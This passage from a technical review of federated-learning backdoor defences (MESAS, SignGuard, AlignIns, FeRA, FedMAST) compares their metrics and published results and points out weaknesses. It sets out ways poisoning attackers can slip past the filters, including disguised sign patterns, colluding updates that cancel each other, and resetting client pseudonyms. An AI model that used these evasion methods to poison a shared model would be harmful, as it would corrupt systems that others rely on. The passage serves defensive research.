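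MESAS also failed to stop the attacks on other datasets and networks. On EMNIST, backdoor accuracy with MESAS was close to 100% in nearly all tests and never fell below 92.05%. MESAS helped more in some other tests. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, it lowered backdoor accuracy from 90.10% to 60.86% for a TaCT backdoor trained with Chameleon. On VGG16, another image network, it lowered backdoor accuracy from 85.12% to 62.13% for a blended backdoor trained with Neurotoxin.

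### A test in which it depended on the data

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained much better results for MESAS in *Two Heads Are Better than One*. They again selected ten of 100 clients per round, but two in ten clients were malicious, and they varied how the clients' data differed. The table summarises MESAS's backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 across five attacks, including DBA, Neurotoxin and an edge-case backdoor.

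| Data | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| IID | 5.2% | 3.11% and 9.92% |
| Gaussian noise added to the images, with a different strength for each client | 9.7% | 7.65% and 12.63% |
| Class shares from a Dirichlet distribution | 10.8% | 8.69% and 16.15% |
| One main class for each group of clients | 11.8% | 9.46% and 14.48% |
| Different numbers of examples | 18.1% | 10.95% and 24.70% |
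| Only two classes per client | 24.6% | 15.00% and 31.72% |

MESAS did worst when each client had only two of the ten classes. Honest clients' updates then differ most in the last layer, where each class has its own parameters. For example, a client with cats and dogs trains different parts of that layer than a client with ships and trucks. Splitting such clients into two groups and dropping the smaller one often separates honest clients from one another, and the attackers can end up in the larger group.

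According to Lyu and colleagues, the published evaluation of MESAS had already included Dirichlet splits and splits with a fixed number of classes per client. Their results therefore conflict with Krauß and Dmitrienko's claim that MESAS separates backdoors from the effects of unusual data better than earlier defences, at least if the claim means that it does so reliably. But other defences had the same problem. With two classes per client, FLAME let one attack reach 52.08% and FreqFed let another reach 71.70%.

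The second-worst condition, different numbers of examples per client, is very common in practice. A client with more data takes more training steps in each pass, so its model usually moves further from the global model. This raises its Euclidean distance and variance even if the client is not malicious.

MESAS had its weakest result on text. On the Sentiment140 tweets, one attack still reached a backdoor accuracy of 54.16% when clients had different numbers of examples, compared with 9.92% when the data was IID.

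There are reasons to be cautious about this comparison. Without any attack, the CIFAR-10 models reached a main-task accuracy of only 63–69%. If their ordinary mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, 3–4% of images would fall in the attacker's class, so the 5.2% for IID data may include almost no successful attacks. By the same reasoning, the results Lyu and colleagues report for their own defence, GeminiGuard, look surprisingly good, at 1.00% or less in every CIFAR-10 test and 0.00% in one.

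### Why the two results differ so much

With MESAS, Dai and colleagues measured backdoor accuracies of about 60–70% for a single-attacker edge-case backdoor on mildly uneven data. Lyu and colleagues measured 8.69% for an edge-case backdoor on data from a Dirichlet distribution. The two studies' results for FLAME differ similarly, at 74–83% and 14.38% respectively, which suggests that the gap comes mainly from the test conditions rather than from a faulty implementation of MESAS.

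The first group attacked a fairly well-trained model in every round for 600 rounds. The attacks in the second group's tests with IID data were evidently easier to stop, since almost every defence kept backdoor accuracy below 10%. The difference in the number of attackers may also have helped MESAS. Among ten clients, two attackers with the same extreme value are enough to trigger the original Levene's test even at a significance level of 1%, while one attacker is not.

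Neither group tested MESAS against an attacker designed to evade its six metrics, because both used adaptive attacks only on their own defences. The attacks that defeated MESAS in the first study therefore did not require knowledge of how it works, and no independent test has used the strong adaptive attacker that Krauß and Dmitrienko designed it to resist. Neither group reports true or false positive rates for MESAS, so it is also unknown how many honest clients it rejects under these conditions.

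## Sign, direction and similarity: SignGuard, AlignIns and a representative-attention defence

Three other defences come closer than Multi-metrics and MESAS to directly comparing the direction of one client's update with another's. SignGuard counts how many parameters an update raises and how many it lowers. AlignIns checks whether a client's largest changes have the same signs as most other clients' changes. FeRA, a "representative-attention" defence, looks for clients whose models are suspiciously similar to each other.

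### The attack that inspired SignGuard

SignGuard was built in 2021, mainly to defend against untargeted attacks, which aim only to make the model worse. An attacker with this aim can choose from a much wider range of harmful updates than one planting a backdoor, and some of those updates are very hard to spot.

In the Little is Enough (LIE) attack, the malicious clients estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $s_j$ of the honest updates for each parameter $j$. They then all send the same update,

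$$g_j = \mu_j - z\,s_j$$

with a small $z$. In the SignGuard experiments $z$ was 0.3, which puts the malicious update at only 30% of a typical honest update's distance from the honest average. Krum would prefer it to most honest updates. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* includes a proof that such an update can also be closer to the average in angle than some honest updates are.

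The attack still does damage, because honest clients usually disagree about a single parameter by more than the size of their average change. Suppose the mean change is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. An attacker who shifts the mean down by 0.3 standard deviations sends 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, which has the wrong sign. Across a whole network, this turns many positive changes into negative ones, which shows up in the sign counts.

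### How SignGuard filters updates

The server computes the median length of all updates and keeps the clients whose updates are between 0.1 and 3 times the median. The lower limit is loose because short updates do little harm.

Separately, the server picks a random 10% of the parameters and computes the shares of each client's changes to them that are positive, negative and zero. It groups clients with similar shares using Mean-Shift, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and accepts the largest group. A client must pass both filters, so the server rejects an update of ordinary length if its sign shares are unusual. The server then shortens any remaining update longer than the median and averages the result.

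An invented update with ten parameters shows why the signs matter:

| Update | Euclidean length | Positive | Negative | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (4, 3, −3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, −1, 0) | 6.78 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Signs flipped: (−4, −3, 3, −2, −2, −1, −1, −1, 1, 0) | 6.78 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Disguised: (−4, −3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 6.78 | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Flipping every sign in an update leaves its length unchanged but swaps its shares of positive and negative values, so the sign filter can catch an attack that the length filter misses. As with the count in MESAS, this works only if the two shares were unequal before the flip.

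The disguised update shows that SignGuard can miss updates pointing in the wrong direction. It reverses two positive and two negative changes, including the three largest, so the numbers of positive and negative changes stay the same. Both of SignGuard's filters treat it like the honest update, although the cosine similarity between the two is −0.52. The SignGuard paper does not test an attacker who exploits this gap, and it leaves attacks tailored to the defence for future work.

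The SignGuard paper notes the problem with equal shares and proposes two variants. SignGuard-Sim adds cosine similarity to the features used for clustering, and SignGuard-Dist adds Euclidean distance. Since the server has no trusted update to compare with, it either compares each client's update with the previous round's average or takes the median of the client's similarities to all the others.

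### SignGuard's results and later record

The main tests used 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and IID data. The table gives main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. In the Min-Max attack, the attacker chooses a malicious update as far as possible from the honest average, but no farther from any honest update than the largest distance between two honest updates. In ByzMean, which SignGuard's designers invented, some malicious clients send a harmful update and the others send whatever makes the overall average equal to that update.

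| Defence | No attack | Sign flipping | LIE | Min-Max | ByzMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.16 | 79.63 | 55.86 | 23.84 | 17.18 |
| Multi-Krum | 93.14 | 92.36 | 42.58 | 21.17 | 50.41 |
| SignGuard | 93.03 | 88.61 | 92.93 | 92.56 | 92.46 |
| SignGuard-Sim | 93.19 | 92.48 | 92.62 | 92.63 | 92.26 |

These were very strong results for the time, especially since SignGuard, unlike Multi-Krum, was not given the number of malicious clients. However, the figures are the best accuracy reached at any point in training, which overstates the performance of any defence whose accuracy fluctuates.

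Unlike most papers in this field, the SignGuard paper also reports what percentage of honest updates and what percentage of malicious updates the server kept, so readers can calculate the detection rates.

| Attack | True positives, SignGuard | False positives, SignGuard | True positives, SignGuard-Sim | False positives, SignGuard-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIE | 100% | 4.7% | 100% | 22.7% |
| ByzMean | 100% | 3.8% | 100% | 22.1% |
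| Sign flipping | 60.9% | 31.3% | 90.2% | 23.6% |

Plain SignGuard did worst against sign flipping, the attack for which sign counts seem best suited. In the ResNet-18 network used, about as many parameters go up as down, so flipping the signs barely changes the counts. Adding cosine similarity raised the true positive rate to 90%, but under the other attacks it made the server reject more than a fifth of the honest clients instead of about a twentieth. With IID data, rejecting them barely lowered accuracy.

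The drawback should be greater on non-IID data. The SignGuard paper tests only the Sim variant on such data, split among clients partly at random and partly in single-class blocks. The variant preserved accuracy better than the competing defences, but the paper reports no detection rates for these tests.

An ablation supports using two filters. Against attackers who flipped the signs of their updates and also made them much longer, main-task accuracy was 25.29% with sign clustering alone, 44.48% with the length filter alone, and 92.43% with both.

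The convergence theorem assumes that the filter works. One condition is that the filtered average stays close to the honest average, and equals it if no attacker gets through. A server that drops honest clients with unusual data breaks this condition even if it catches every attacker. With non-IID data, the error bound keeps a term $\beta\kappa^2/(1-\beta)^2$ even when detection is perfect, where $\beta$ is the malicious share of clients and $\kappa$ limits how far a client's true gradient can be from the global one. The term remains because the model can't learn from the excluded clients' data.

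Later tests also found SignGuard strong against the attacks it was designed for. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, tested it against ByzMean on CIFAR-10 with Dirichlet parameters from 0.3 to 0.7 and with IID data. Main-task accuracy stayed between 84.7% and 89.2%, whereas plain averaging never exceeded 21%. *FLAegis* (2025), which introduced a competing defence, reports that SignGuard resisted attacks such as label flipping but did poorly against more complex ones. It attributes this partly to the original evaluation's use of IID data, but this explanation overlooks the tests of the Sim variant.

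There is much less evidence on how SignGuard handles backdoors. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of research on distributed backdoors, lists only one such attack as tested against SignGuard, in which each malicious client plants a different trigger. SignGuard is therefore best seen as an early defence against untargeted poisoning. Later defences refined its main idea of looking at signs.

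### AlignIns: which way the important parameters move

Xu and colleagues designed AlignIns to defend against backdoor attacks. They argue that counting the signs of all parameters hides the signs of the few that matter, because most parameters are unimportant. AlignIns therefore checks signs only for the parameters a client changed most, and adds a cosine measure of the update's overall direction.

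The cosine measure, temporal direction alignment, compares client $i$'s update with the current global model:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\Delta_i\cdot w_t}{\|\Delta_i\|_2\,\|w_t\|_2}$$

This measure is far more sensitive to the update than the whole-model cosine in Multi-metrics. For a global model (10, 0, 0) and the updates (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87, 0), the whole-model cosines are 0.997 and 0.996, while the values of $\omega$ are 0.5 and −0.5. But either measure can have the same value for two clients whose updates point in opposite directions.

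The sign measure closes part of this gap. For every parameter, the server takes a vote among the clients on whether it should go up or down:

$$p = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_i)\Big)$$

It then selects the $k$ parameters that client $i$ changed most and computes the share of them whose sign agrees with the vote:

$$\rho_i = 1-\frac{\|(\mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_i)-p)\odot \mathrm{Top}_k(\Delta_i)\|_0}{k}$$

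Here $\mathrm{Top}_k(\Delta_i)$ is 1 for the selected parameters and 0 for all others, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries. Xu and colleagues call this masked principal sign alignment and set $k$ to 30% of the parameters.

This measure exposes the disguised update from the ten-parameter example. Suppose the vote has the same signs as the honest update. With $k=3$, the honest update scores 1 and the disguised update scores 0, because the disguise reversed the three largest changes. If the server compared all ten signs, the disguised update would still score 0.6.

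In tests by Xu and colleagues, AlignIns kept backdoor accuracy below 3% under Neurotoxin, although Abacha and colleagues argue that alignment checks are weak against attacks of this kind. AlignIns selects the parameters that each client changed most. For a Neurotoxin attacker, these are parameters that honest clients rarely change and have little reason to agree on, so the attacker's agreement with the vote should be low.

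### Standardising around the median

AlignIns turns each of the two measures into a score,

$$\lambda_i = \frac{x_i-\mathrm{median}(x)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the ordinary standard deviation. It keeps a client only if both scores are between −1 and 1. Finally, it shortens every remaining update that is longer than the median of those it kept, and averages them.

When there are many attackers, measuring distance from the median instead of the mean makes them easier to distinguish from honest clients. In the MESAS example with nine extreme attackers among 20 clients, the attackers are 1.1 standard deviations from the mean and the honest clients are 0.9, so the two groups are nearly impossible to tell apart. The attackers are 2.0 standard deviations from the median, while the honest clients are almost zero.

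The limit of one standard deviation is strict, though. If both measures were normally distributed, then in a round without an attack the limit would exclude 32% of honest clients on each measure, and 53% overall if the measures were independent. Xu and colleagues do not report true or false positive rates.

AlignIns also excludes clients that agree with the majority too closely. This defeats one of the paper's two adaptive attacks, in which the attacker gives every parameter the majority sign. The update's alignment is then exactly 1, which no honest client reaches. In the other attack, each malicious client copies the signs of a randomly chosen honest update. Backdoor accuracy was at most 2.34% under both attacks. A more careful attacker would aim for a typical alignment, but the paper did not test this.

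### What the guarantee covers

Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the expected squared distance between AlignIns's output $\tilde\Delta$ and the average of all honest updates $\bar\Delta_H$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\Delta-\bar\Delta_H\|^2 \le \Big(1+\frac{m}{n-2m}\Big)\Big(\Big(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+1\Big)(2\nu+\zeta)+8c^2\Big)$$

Of the $n$ clients, $m$ are malicious. The noise in honest clients' training is $\nu$, the differences between their data are $\zeta$, and the server shortens updates to length $c$. The proof requires $m < n/(3+\varepsilon)$ for some positive $\varepsilon$, so fewer than a third of the clients can be malicious. It also requires a small local learning rate and filters loose enough to keep at least $n-2m$ clients.

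The proof of this guarantee relies only on how many updates the server keeps and on their limited length, so the same bound would hold for a server that chose its $n-2m$ clients at random. The guarantee is therefore not evidence that the alignment measures work. The bound is also very loose, since it always exceeds $8c^2$. An average of shortened updates can't be longer than $c$, so if the honest average isn't longer than $c$ either, the squared distance between them is at most $4c^2$, whatever the attacker does.

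### AlignIns in its designers' tests

In the main tests, 20 clients took part in every round, four of them malicious. The attackers used BadNet (ordinary training on images with a trigger), DBA or Neurotoxin, and poisoned 30% or 50% of their data. The table gives the average backdoor accuracy over these six cases, calculated from the individual results because some published averages for non-IID data do not match them. The non-IID tests used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Lockdown is a defence that makes each client train only part of the network.

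| Defence | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | CIFAR-100, IID | CIFAR-100, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (no defence) | 61.7% | 60.2% | 97.5% | 98.9% |
| FoolsGold | 42.6% | 35.8% | 70.8% | 70.2% |
| Lockdown | 6.9% | 5.2% | 27.4% | 16.9% |
| AlignIns | 2.2% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Perfect removal of attackers | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

AlignIns performed nearly as well as a server given the attackers' identities, and it beat Multi-metrics, among other defences. It also remained effective when the server sampled 20 of 100 clients per round, with a backdoor accuracy under the BadNet attack of 0.92% on IID data and 1.90% on non-IID data.

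Without an attack, AlignIns had lower main-task accuracy than FedAvg, by about one point on CIFAR-10 and on IID CIFAR-100, and by 4.2 points on non-IID CIFAR-100. Wrongly rejecting honest clients should reduce accuracy most in the last case, because with 100 classes a rejected client is more likely to hold data that few others have.

The ablation is the most surprising part of the evaluation. These figures are backdoor accuracies on CIFAR-10 under BadNet:

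| Version | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Sign alignment only | 2.88% | 94.07% |
| Cosine alignment only | 3.82% | 77.58% |
| Both | 2.04% | 47.04% |
| Both, plus shortening long updates | 2.44% | 1.70% |

On IID data, either measure alone was enough against the backdoor. On non-IID data, the backdoor succeeded almost half the time even with both, and shortening long updates was decisive. AlignIns therefore depends heavily on limiting the length of updates after filtering, even though Xu and colleagues motivate it by arguing, perhaps correctly, that length is a poor way to detect backdoors.

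AlignIns is also sensitive to its two cut-offs on non-IID CIFAR-10. Raising both from one standard deviation to two increased backdoor accuracy to 57.47% under BadNet and 81.33% under PGD. Halving only the cosine cut-off raised backdoor accuracy under PGD from 2.31% to 63.60%, even though it should make the filter stricter. This can happen if the filter removes honest clients but keeps an attacker. On CIFAR-100, none of these changes had much effect.

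### FeRA: looking at what the models compute

*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) presents FeRA (Federated Representative-Attention), which examines both the parameters of a client's model and how the model processes images. "Attention" here means how variation is spread out and is unrelated to the attention layers of language models.

The server keeps 64 images, runs them through each client's model and the global model, and records the activations in the last layer before the output. For client $i$, the difference between the two sets of activations is a table $D_i$ with one row per image. FeRA computes two scores from this table. The spectral score $\sigma_i$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of $D_i$, which measures how much the change varies from image to image along the direction in which it varies most. The spatial score $\delta_i=\|D_i\|_F$, the square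 root of the sum of the squared entries, measures the total change.

Obioma and colleagues treat low values as suspicious. They argue that a backdoor needs stable activations to keep working for hundreds of rounds, whereas honest clients' varied data makes activations vary in many directions. In their measurements, the five largest eigenvalues were on average 68% lower for malicious clients than for honest ones. They don't yet have a theory that explains when this should happen.

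To combine the scores, FeRA first puts them on a common scale:

$$\tilde\sigma_i=\frac{\sigma_i-\mathrm{median}(\sigma)}{\mathrm{IQR}(\sigma)}$$

The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the middle half of the values. Suppose seven clients have spectral scores of 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 40. The median is 7 and the interquartile range is 3, so the client at 2 gets −1.67. An ordinary z-score would be only about −0.7. FeRA does the same for the spatial scores and computes the weighted sum

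$$s_i = 0.6\,\tilde\sigma_i + 0.4\,\tilde\delta_i$$

If the client at 2 has a standardised spatial score of −1.2, its combined score is −1.48.

FeRA uses only the ranking of the combined scores, so standardising the individual scores has a limited effect. Subtracting the median shifts every client equally and changes no ranks. Dividing by the interquartile range affects the ranking only by setting the relative weight of the two scores. The interquartile range is also less robust than the median, since attackers who make up more than a quarter of a round can shift it, and the tests allowed up to 40% attackers.

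With 64 images, the definitions of the two scores imply $\delta_i^2 \ge 63\,\sigma_i$, so a high spectral score forces the spatial score up as well. Obioma and colleagues write the opposite, that an attacker who keeps the spectral score high must lower the spatial score.

### FeRA's decision rule

Two more measures use the clients' parameters. One is the cosine similarity between the client's model and the global model. The other, mutual similarity, is the client's highest cosine similarity to any other client's model:

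$$\max_{j\neq i}\cos(w_i,w_j)$$

Obioma and colleagues interpret high similarity between clients' models as a sign of collusion. Colluding clients all train their models to associate the same trigger with the same class, so their models should become similar even if the rest of their data differ.

A consistency filter flags a client only if its combined score and its similarity to the global model are both in the lower half for that round and its mutual similarity is in roughly the top 40%. A separate norm-inflation filter divides each client's spectral score by the round's median and flags clients whose result is more than six median absolute deviations above the typical value.

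The consistency filter excludes a client only when all three metrics are abnormal, whereas MESAS needs just one. Requiring all three protects honest clients who are unusual in a single respect, but it also lets an attacker escape by looking normal on one metric. The Anticipate attack, which deliberately increases variation, escaped this way. Its backdoor accuracy was 95.53% with the consistency filter alone, and adding the norm-inflation filter reduced it to 1.84%. An attacker could still aim for the space between the two filters, with a combined score somewhat above the median.

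FeRA multiplies the updates of flagged clients by 0.1 instead of excluding them. This softens the effect of false positives, but a fixed factor doesn't limit an attacker's influence. If a flagged client has scaled its update up tenfold, the update has the same influence as an unscaled, unflagged one. SignGuard and AlignIns avoid this problem by shortening long updates to the median length.

### FeRA's results and the data behind them

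The abstract's headline figure, an average backdoor accuracy of 1.67% on non-IID data, comes from a single attack (Neurotoxin) on CIFAR-10 at Dirichlet parameters of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A broader test with eight attacks gives a better picture:

| Dirichlet parameter | Average backdoor accuracy | Highest backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.63% | 18.69% |
| 0.2 | 1.92% | 6.25% |
| 0.5 | 1.70% | 5.13% |
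| 0.7 | 2.75% | 5.90% |
| 1.0 | 1.47% | 2.94% |

FeRA performed well except when the data was very uneven across clients. Obioma and colleagues label the last row IID, but a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0 still gives clients clearly different mixes of classes.

The FeRA paper also reports detection rates under Neurotoxin. In three runs with default settings, the true positive rate was 94% each time, while the false positive rate was 16%, 26% and 36%. False positives do less harm in FeRA than in a defence that excludes clients, but in one of these runs FeRA still cut the contributions of more than a third of the honest clients by 90%. The published precision implies that a fifth to a third of the clients were malicious, which contradicts the stated 10%.

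In a test with ten clients, Obioma and colleagues compared FeRA with FoolsGold and RLR, a defence that reverses the update for parameters on which the clients' signs disagree. Six of their figures for these two baselines are within 0.1 points of those Xu and colleagues had already published, although the two teams describe different networks and numbers of clients. Separate experiments would rarely agree this closely, so these figures should not count as independent evidence.

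Backdoor accuracy under FeRA rose from 1.35% to 92.84% when it used activations from an early, a middle and the last hidden layer together. FeRA also did worse on small networks for handwritten characters, where backdoor accuracy reached 15.26%. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who limited the update's length, imitated the direction of honest updates and phased in the attack over ten rounds reached 10.92%. That attacker did not try to raise the combined score, which might have been more effective.

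SignGuard and AlignIns do not need the server's 64 images, which in these tests came from the test set. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), an evaluation of similar defences for detecting network intrusions, warns that this kind of leakage inflates reported robustness. Leakage probably explains little of the robustness reported here, because when Obioma and colleagues repeated the Neurotoxin test with 64 images from CIFAR-100, whose classes are different, backdoor accuracy rose only from 1.35% to 3.64%. More worryingly, no defence in *When Does Trust Help?* worked against strong triggers, including one that compares internal representations as FeRA does.

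### Is similarity or dissimilarity the warning sign?

Krum, FLAME and SignGuard treat clients as suspicious when their updates differ from those of other clients, whereas FoolsGold and FeRA's mutual similarity metric do so when the updates are too similar.

Defences that flag dissimilar updates mistake honest clients with unusual data for attackers. They also miss attackers whose updates are close to the centre, as in LIE. But LIE attackers all send the same update, so FoolsGold's rule, which penalises similar updates, would apply to them directly.

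Treating similarity as a sign of attack fails when an attacker has no accomplices or when honest updates align, which Abacha and colleagues point out can happen even on non-IID data. Lone attackers matter more for FeRA than its true positive rate of 94% suggests. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, about 41% of malicious updates arrive in a round with no other attacker. The model most similar to the attacker's is then an honest client's, so collusion can't fully explain the 94% rate.

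FoolsGold's results vary widely with the attack and the setting. In CIFAR-10 tests by Xu and colleagues, it kept backdoor accuracy below 4% under Neurotoxin, but under BadNet the figure reached between 20% and 83%. They explain that Neurotoxin restricts all attackers to the same parameters, which makes their updates alike. Obioma and colleagues measured 68–78% for FoolsGold under Neurotoxin. Their server selected only a tenth of the clients per round, so attackers appeared together less often and FoolsGold had less history to compare. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026), FoolsGold held BadNet to about 3% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 2.7% to 8.4% for AlignIns.

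Colluding attackers can also avoid sending similar updates. Suppose two attackers want to add an update $b$ to the average. One sends $b+r$ and the other $b-r$, where $r$ is as long as $b$ and at a right angle to it. The two updates have a cosine similarity of 0, but $r$ cancels in the sum and leaves $2b$. Each update is only about 1.4 times as long as $b$. Lian and colleagues describe published attacks that work this way and note that they defeat the signal most server-side filters rely on. Against FeRA, the attackers would need to defeat only the mutual-similarity condition, because the consistency filter flags only clients that meet all three of its conditions.

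## FedMAST: structure, spectrum and client history

Multi-metrics, MESAS, SignGuard, AlignIns and FeRA judge a client almost entirely by what it sends in the current round. An attacker whose updates are only slightly unusual can keep taking part, because the server never adds up the small deviations from round to round. *FLARE* (2025), which introduces a reputation score for clients, describes a related weakness in round-by-round defences, which are vulnerable to clients that behave honestly for several rounds before they attack.

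In September 2026, Subramanian, Khan and Islam introduced FedMAST (Federated Multi-Axis Structural Tracing) in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*. The server computes 28 features of each update and keeps a record of each client across rounds. The idea is that an attacker who hides one trace tends to leave another, such as an unusual distribution of changes across layers or a small shift that recurs every time the client takes part.

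Earlier defences that used client history had trouble with non-IID data. FLDetector predicts each client's model from earlier models and flags the client if the predicted and actual models differ strongly over several rounds (*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, 2025). In the tests of *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), FLDetector often failed to identify the malicious clients, and the paper attributes this to non-IID data. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, recommends such filters against backdoors when data are IID, but advises using them more cautiously on non-IID data to limit false positives.

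### Four newer attacks

FedMAST's tests include constrain-and-scale, DBA and four attacks that go to greater lengths to avoid detection:

- Neurotoxin, which targets parameters that honest clients rarely change, can double how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker stops, according to Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*.
- BC-Layers, from *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023), poisons only the few layers that the backdoor depends on.
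- Layer-wise gradient alignment (LGA) brings each layer of the malicious update close to the direction of honest updates. It comes from Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning via Adaptive Layer-wise Gradient Alignment*.
- 3DFed gives malicious clients different roles, including that of decoy. According to Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, the attacker also finds out whether the server accepted the backdoored models and adapts the next ones.

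### From features to scores

The server first computes 22 structural features in five families. In the table, the head is the network's last layer, which chooses the class.

| Family | Features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 4 | Length of the update, its distance from the round's average and from earlier updates, and its angle to the round's average |
| Alignment | 4 | Agreement in direction and sign with the other clients and with earlier updates |
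| Layer energy | 5 | How much of the change is in the head and in the last stage before it |
| Spectrum and shape | 5 | Whether a few patterns or a few parameters dominate the change |
| Cross-layer | 4 | Direction of single layers, and how evenly the head's change covers the classes |

It then standardises each feature within the round:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mathrm{median}(x)}{1.4826\;\mathrm{MAD}(x)}$$

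The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the values are normally distributed. For the five updates with lengths 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.1 and 3.0, the median is 1.1 and the MAD is 0.1, so the long update has a z-value of 12.8. An ordinary z-score would be only about 2.

From these values and six further spectral features, the server computes seven scores:

| Score | What it measures | Use |
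|---|---|---|
| Round | Deviation from the other clients in this round | Vote |
| Squeeze | Joint deviation on four fixed pairs of features | Vote |
| History | Deviation of the standardised features from those of earlier accepted updates | Vote |
| Anchor | Deviation of the raw features from those of earlier accepted updates | Checks on the accepted group |
| Trajectory | Changes in a client's features over its appearances | Ranking |
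| Momentum | How suspicious the client looked in earlier rounds | Ranking |
| Spectral drift | A shift in the spectrum that keeps the same direction | Separate flag |

To compute the round score, the server averages the two largest absolute z-values in each of the five families and takes the highest average. For example, a family with z-values of 0.5, −1, 2 and 4 contributes (2 + 4)/2 = 3. One unusual feature therefore raises the score less than two unusual features in the same family.

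The squeeze score looks at pairs in which an attacker who suppresses one feature may enlarge the other. One pair combines the update's distance from earlier updates with the size of the change in a late layer, since an attacker could keep the whole update close to normal while concentrating the change there. For each pair the server computes

$$\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}$$

and it keeps the largest result. A client with z-values of 2 and 3 on a pair gets $\sqrt{13}\approx 3.6$.

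Subramanian and colleagues describe the squeeze score as a test of whether two related features remain coherent, but the formula does not use the relation between them. Clients with z-values of (2, 2) and (2, −2) both score 2.8, even if the two features normally rise together and only the second client breaks that pattern. The whitening in Multi-metrics would distinguish the two clients. The squeeze score mainly gives more weight to clients that deviate on both features of a pair, and it cannot exceed 1.41 times the larger z-value.

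Even so, the score was useful in practice. When Subramanian and colleagues removed it in a constrain-and-scale test, the true positive rate fell from 99% to 92%.

### Adding up small shifts

The six separate features describe the spectrum of the changes in layers 2, 3 and 4. The server writes each layer's change as a matrix and decomposes it into simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. From these strengths it computes two features per layer, the strongest pattern's share of the total and the spectral entropy, which is higher when the strength is spread more evenly. If four patterns have strengths 1, 1, 1 and 1, the top share is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. With strengths 7, 1, 1 and 1, the top share is 0.70 and the entropy is 0.94.

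The server standardises these features, averages them over the layers and subtracts the top share from the entropy:

$$s=\bar z_{\text{entropy}}-\bar z_{\text{top share}}$$

A positive $s$ means that the client's changes are spread over more patterns than is typical for the round. Each time the client returns, the server updates a running total:

$$D_{\text{new}}=0.7\,D_{\text{old}}+0.3\,s$$

The sign matters because random deviations partly cancel, while deviations in a constant direction do not. A client that scores 0.8 every time keeps a running total of 0.8. If a client's scores alternate between 0.8 and −0.8, its total after five appearances is 0.30. If the server ignored the signs, both clients would have a total of 0.8. For independent random scores, the spread of the running total eventually falls to about 42% of the spread of a single score.

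An honest client's data also stay much the same from round to round, so a steady shift doesn't prove an attack. The server flags only high positive totals, so this score cannot flag an attacker whose changes are concentrated in fewer patterns than usual, which makes the total negative.

FedMAST needs a stable pseudonym for each client, because the server must recognise returning clients to keep the running total. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish two settings. When organisations such as hospitals or banks train together, there are typically 2 to 100 clients, and the server can address each by its identifier in every round. When phones train together, the server has no client identifiers, and a device will probably take part only once.

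FedMAST doesn't use the spectral flag until a client has appeared five times. In its tests, which sample ten of 100 clients per round, that would take 50 rounds on average. Most phones would never appear that often. An attacker who can return under a new pseudonym would also reset the count, a case Subramanian and colleagues leave for future work.

### The vote and the cautious average

In FedMAST, the server votes on each client using its round, squeeze and history scores. The threshold for each score is roughly the median plus three times the scaled median absolute deviation, computed across the clients in the round. The server normally rejects a client if at least two of its scores exceed their thresholds.

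All three scores use the same 22 features, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Each flagged at least 99.5% of malicious updates under Neurotoxin, BC-Layers and 3DFed, but less than 2% under LGA. The vote therefore protects honest clients much less than three independent tests would. If three independent tests each wrongly flagged 5% of honest clients, at least two would agree on only 0.7% of them.

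The spectral flag needs no second vote and applies to clients whose running total is above both 0.5 and the 85th percentile of all clients with at least five appearances. It can therefore flag no more than about 15% of those clients at any time. In the LGA test, three of the ten clients in each attacked round were malicious, and the flag caught 89% of their updates. That catch rate would be impossible if 30% of the identities had been malicious, so a few malicious identities must have taken part much more often than the honest ones. An attacker who spread the same number of updates over more identities might get many of those updates past the flag.

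The server also compares groups of clients with the history. If the clients in a round split into two clusters and one is at least 1.5 times as far from the historical centre as the other, the server keeps the nearer cluster, after removing its most suspicious clients. Otherwise, if the vote has left fewer than five clients, the server readmits the least suspicious of those rejected. If the accepted clients are then much farther from the history than the rejected ones, the filter has probably kept the wrong group, and the server selects again by distance from the history.

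This comparison makes FedMAST less dependent on an honest majority in each round. Unlike MESAS, FedMAST can keep the smaller of two groups if that group is closer to past honest updates, but this works only if the history is free of malicious updates.

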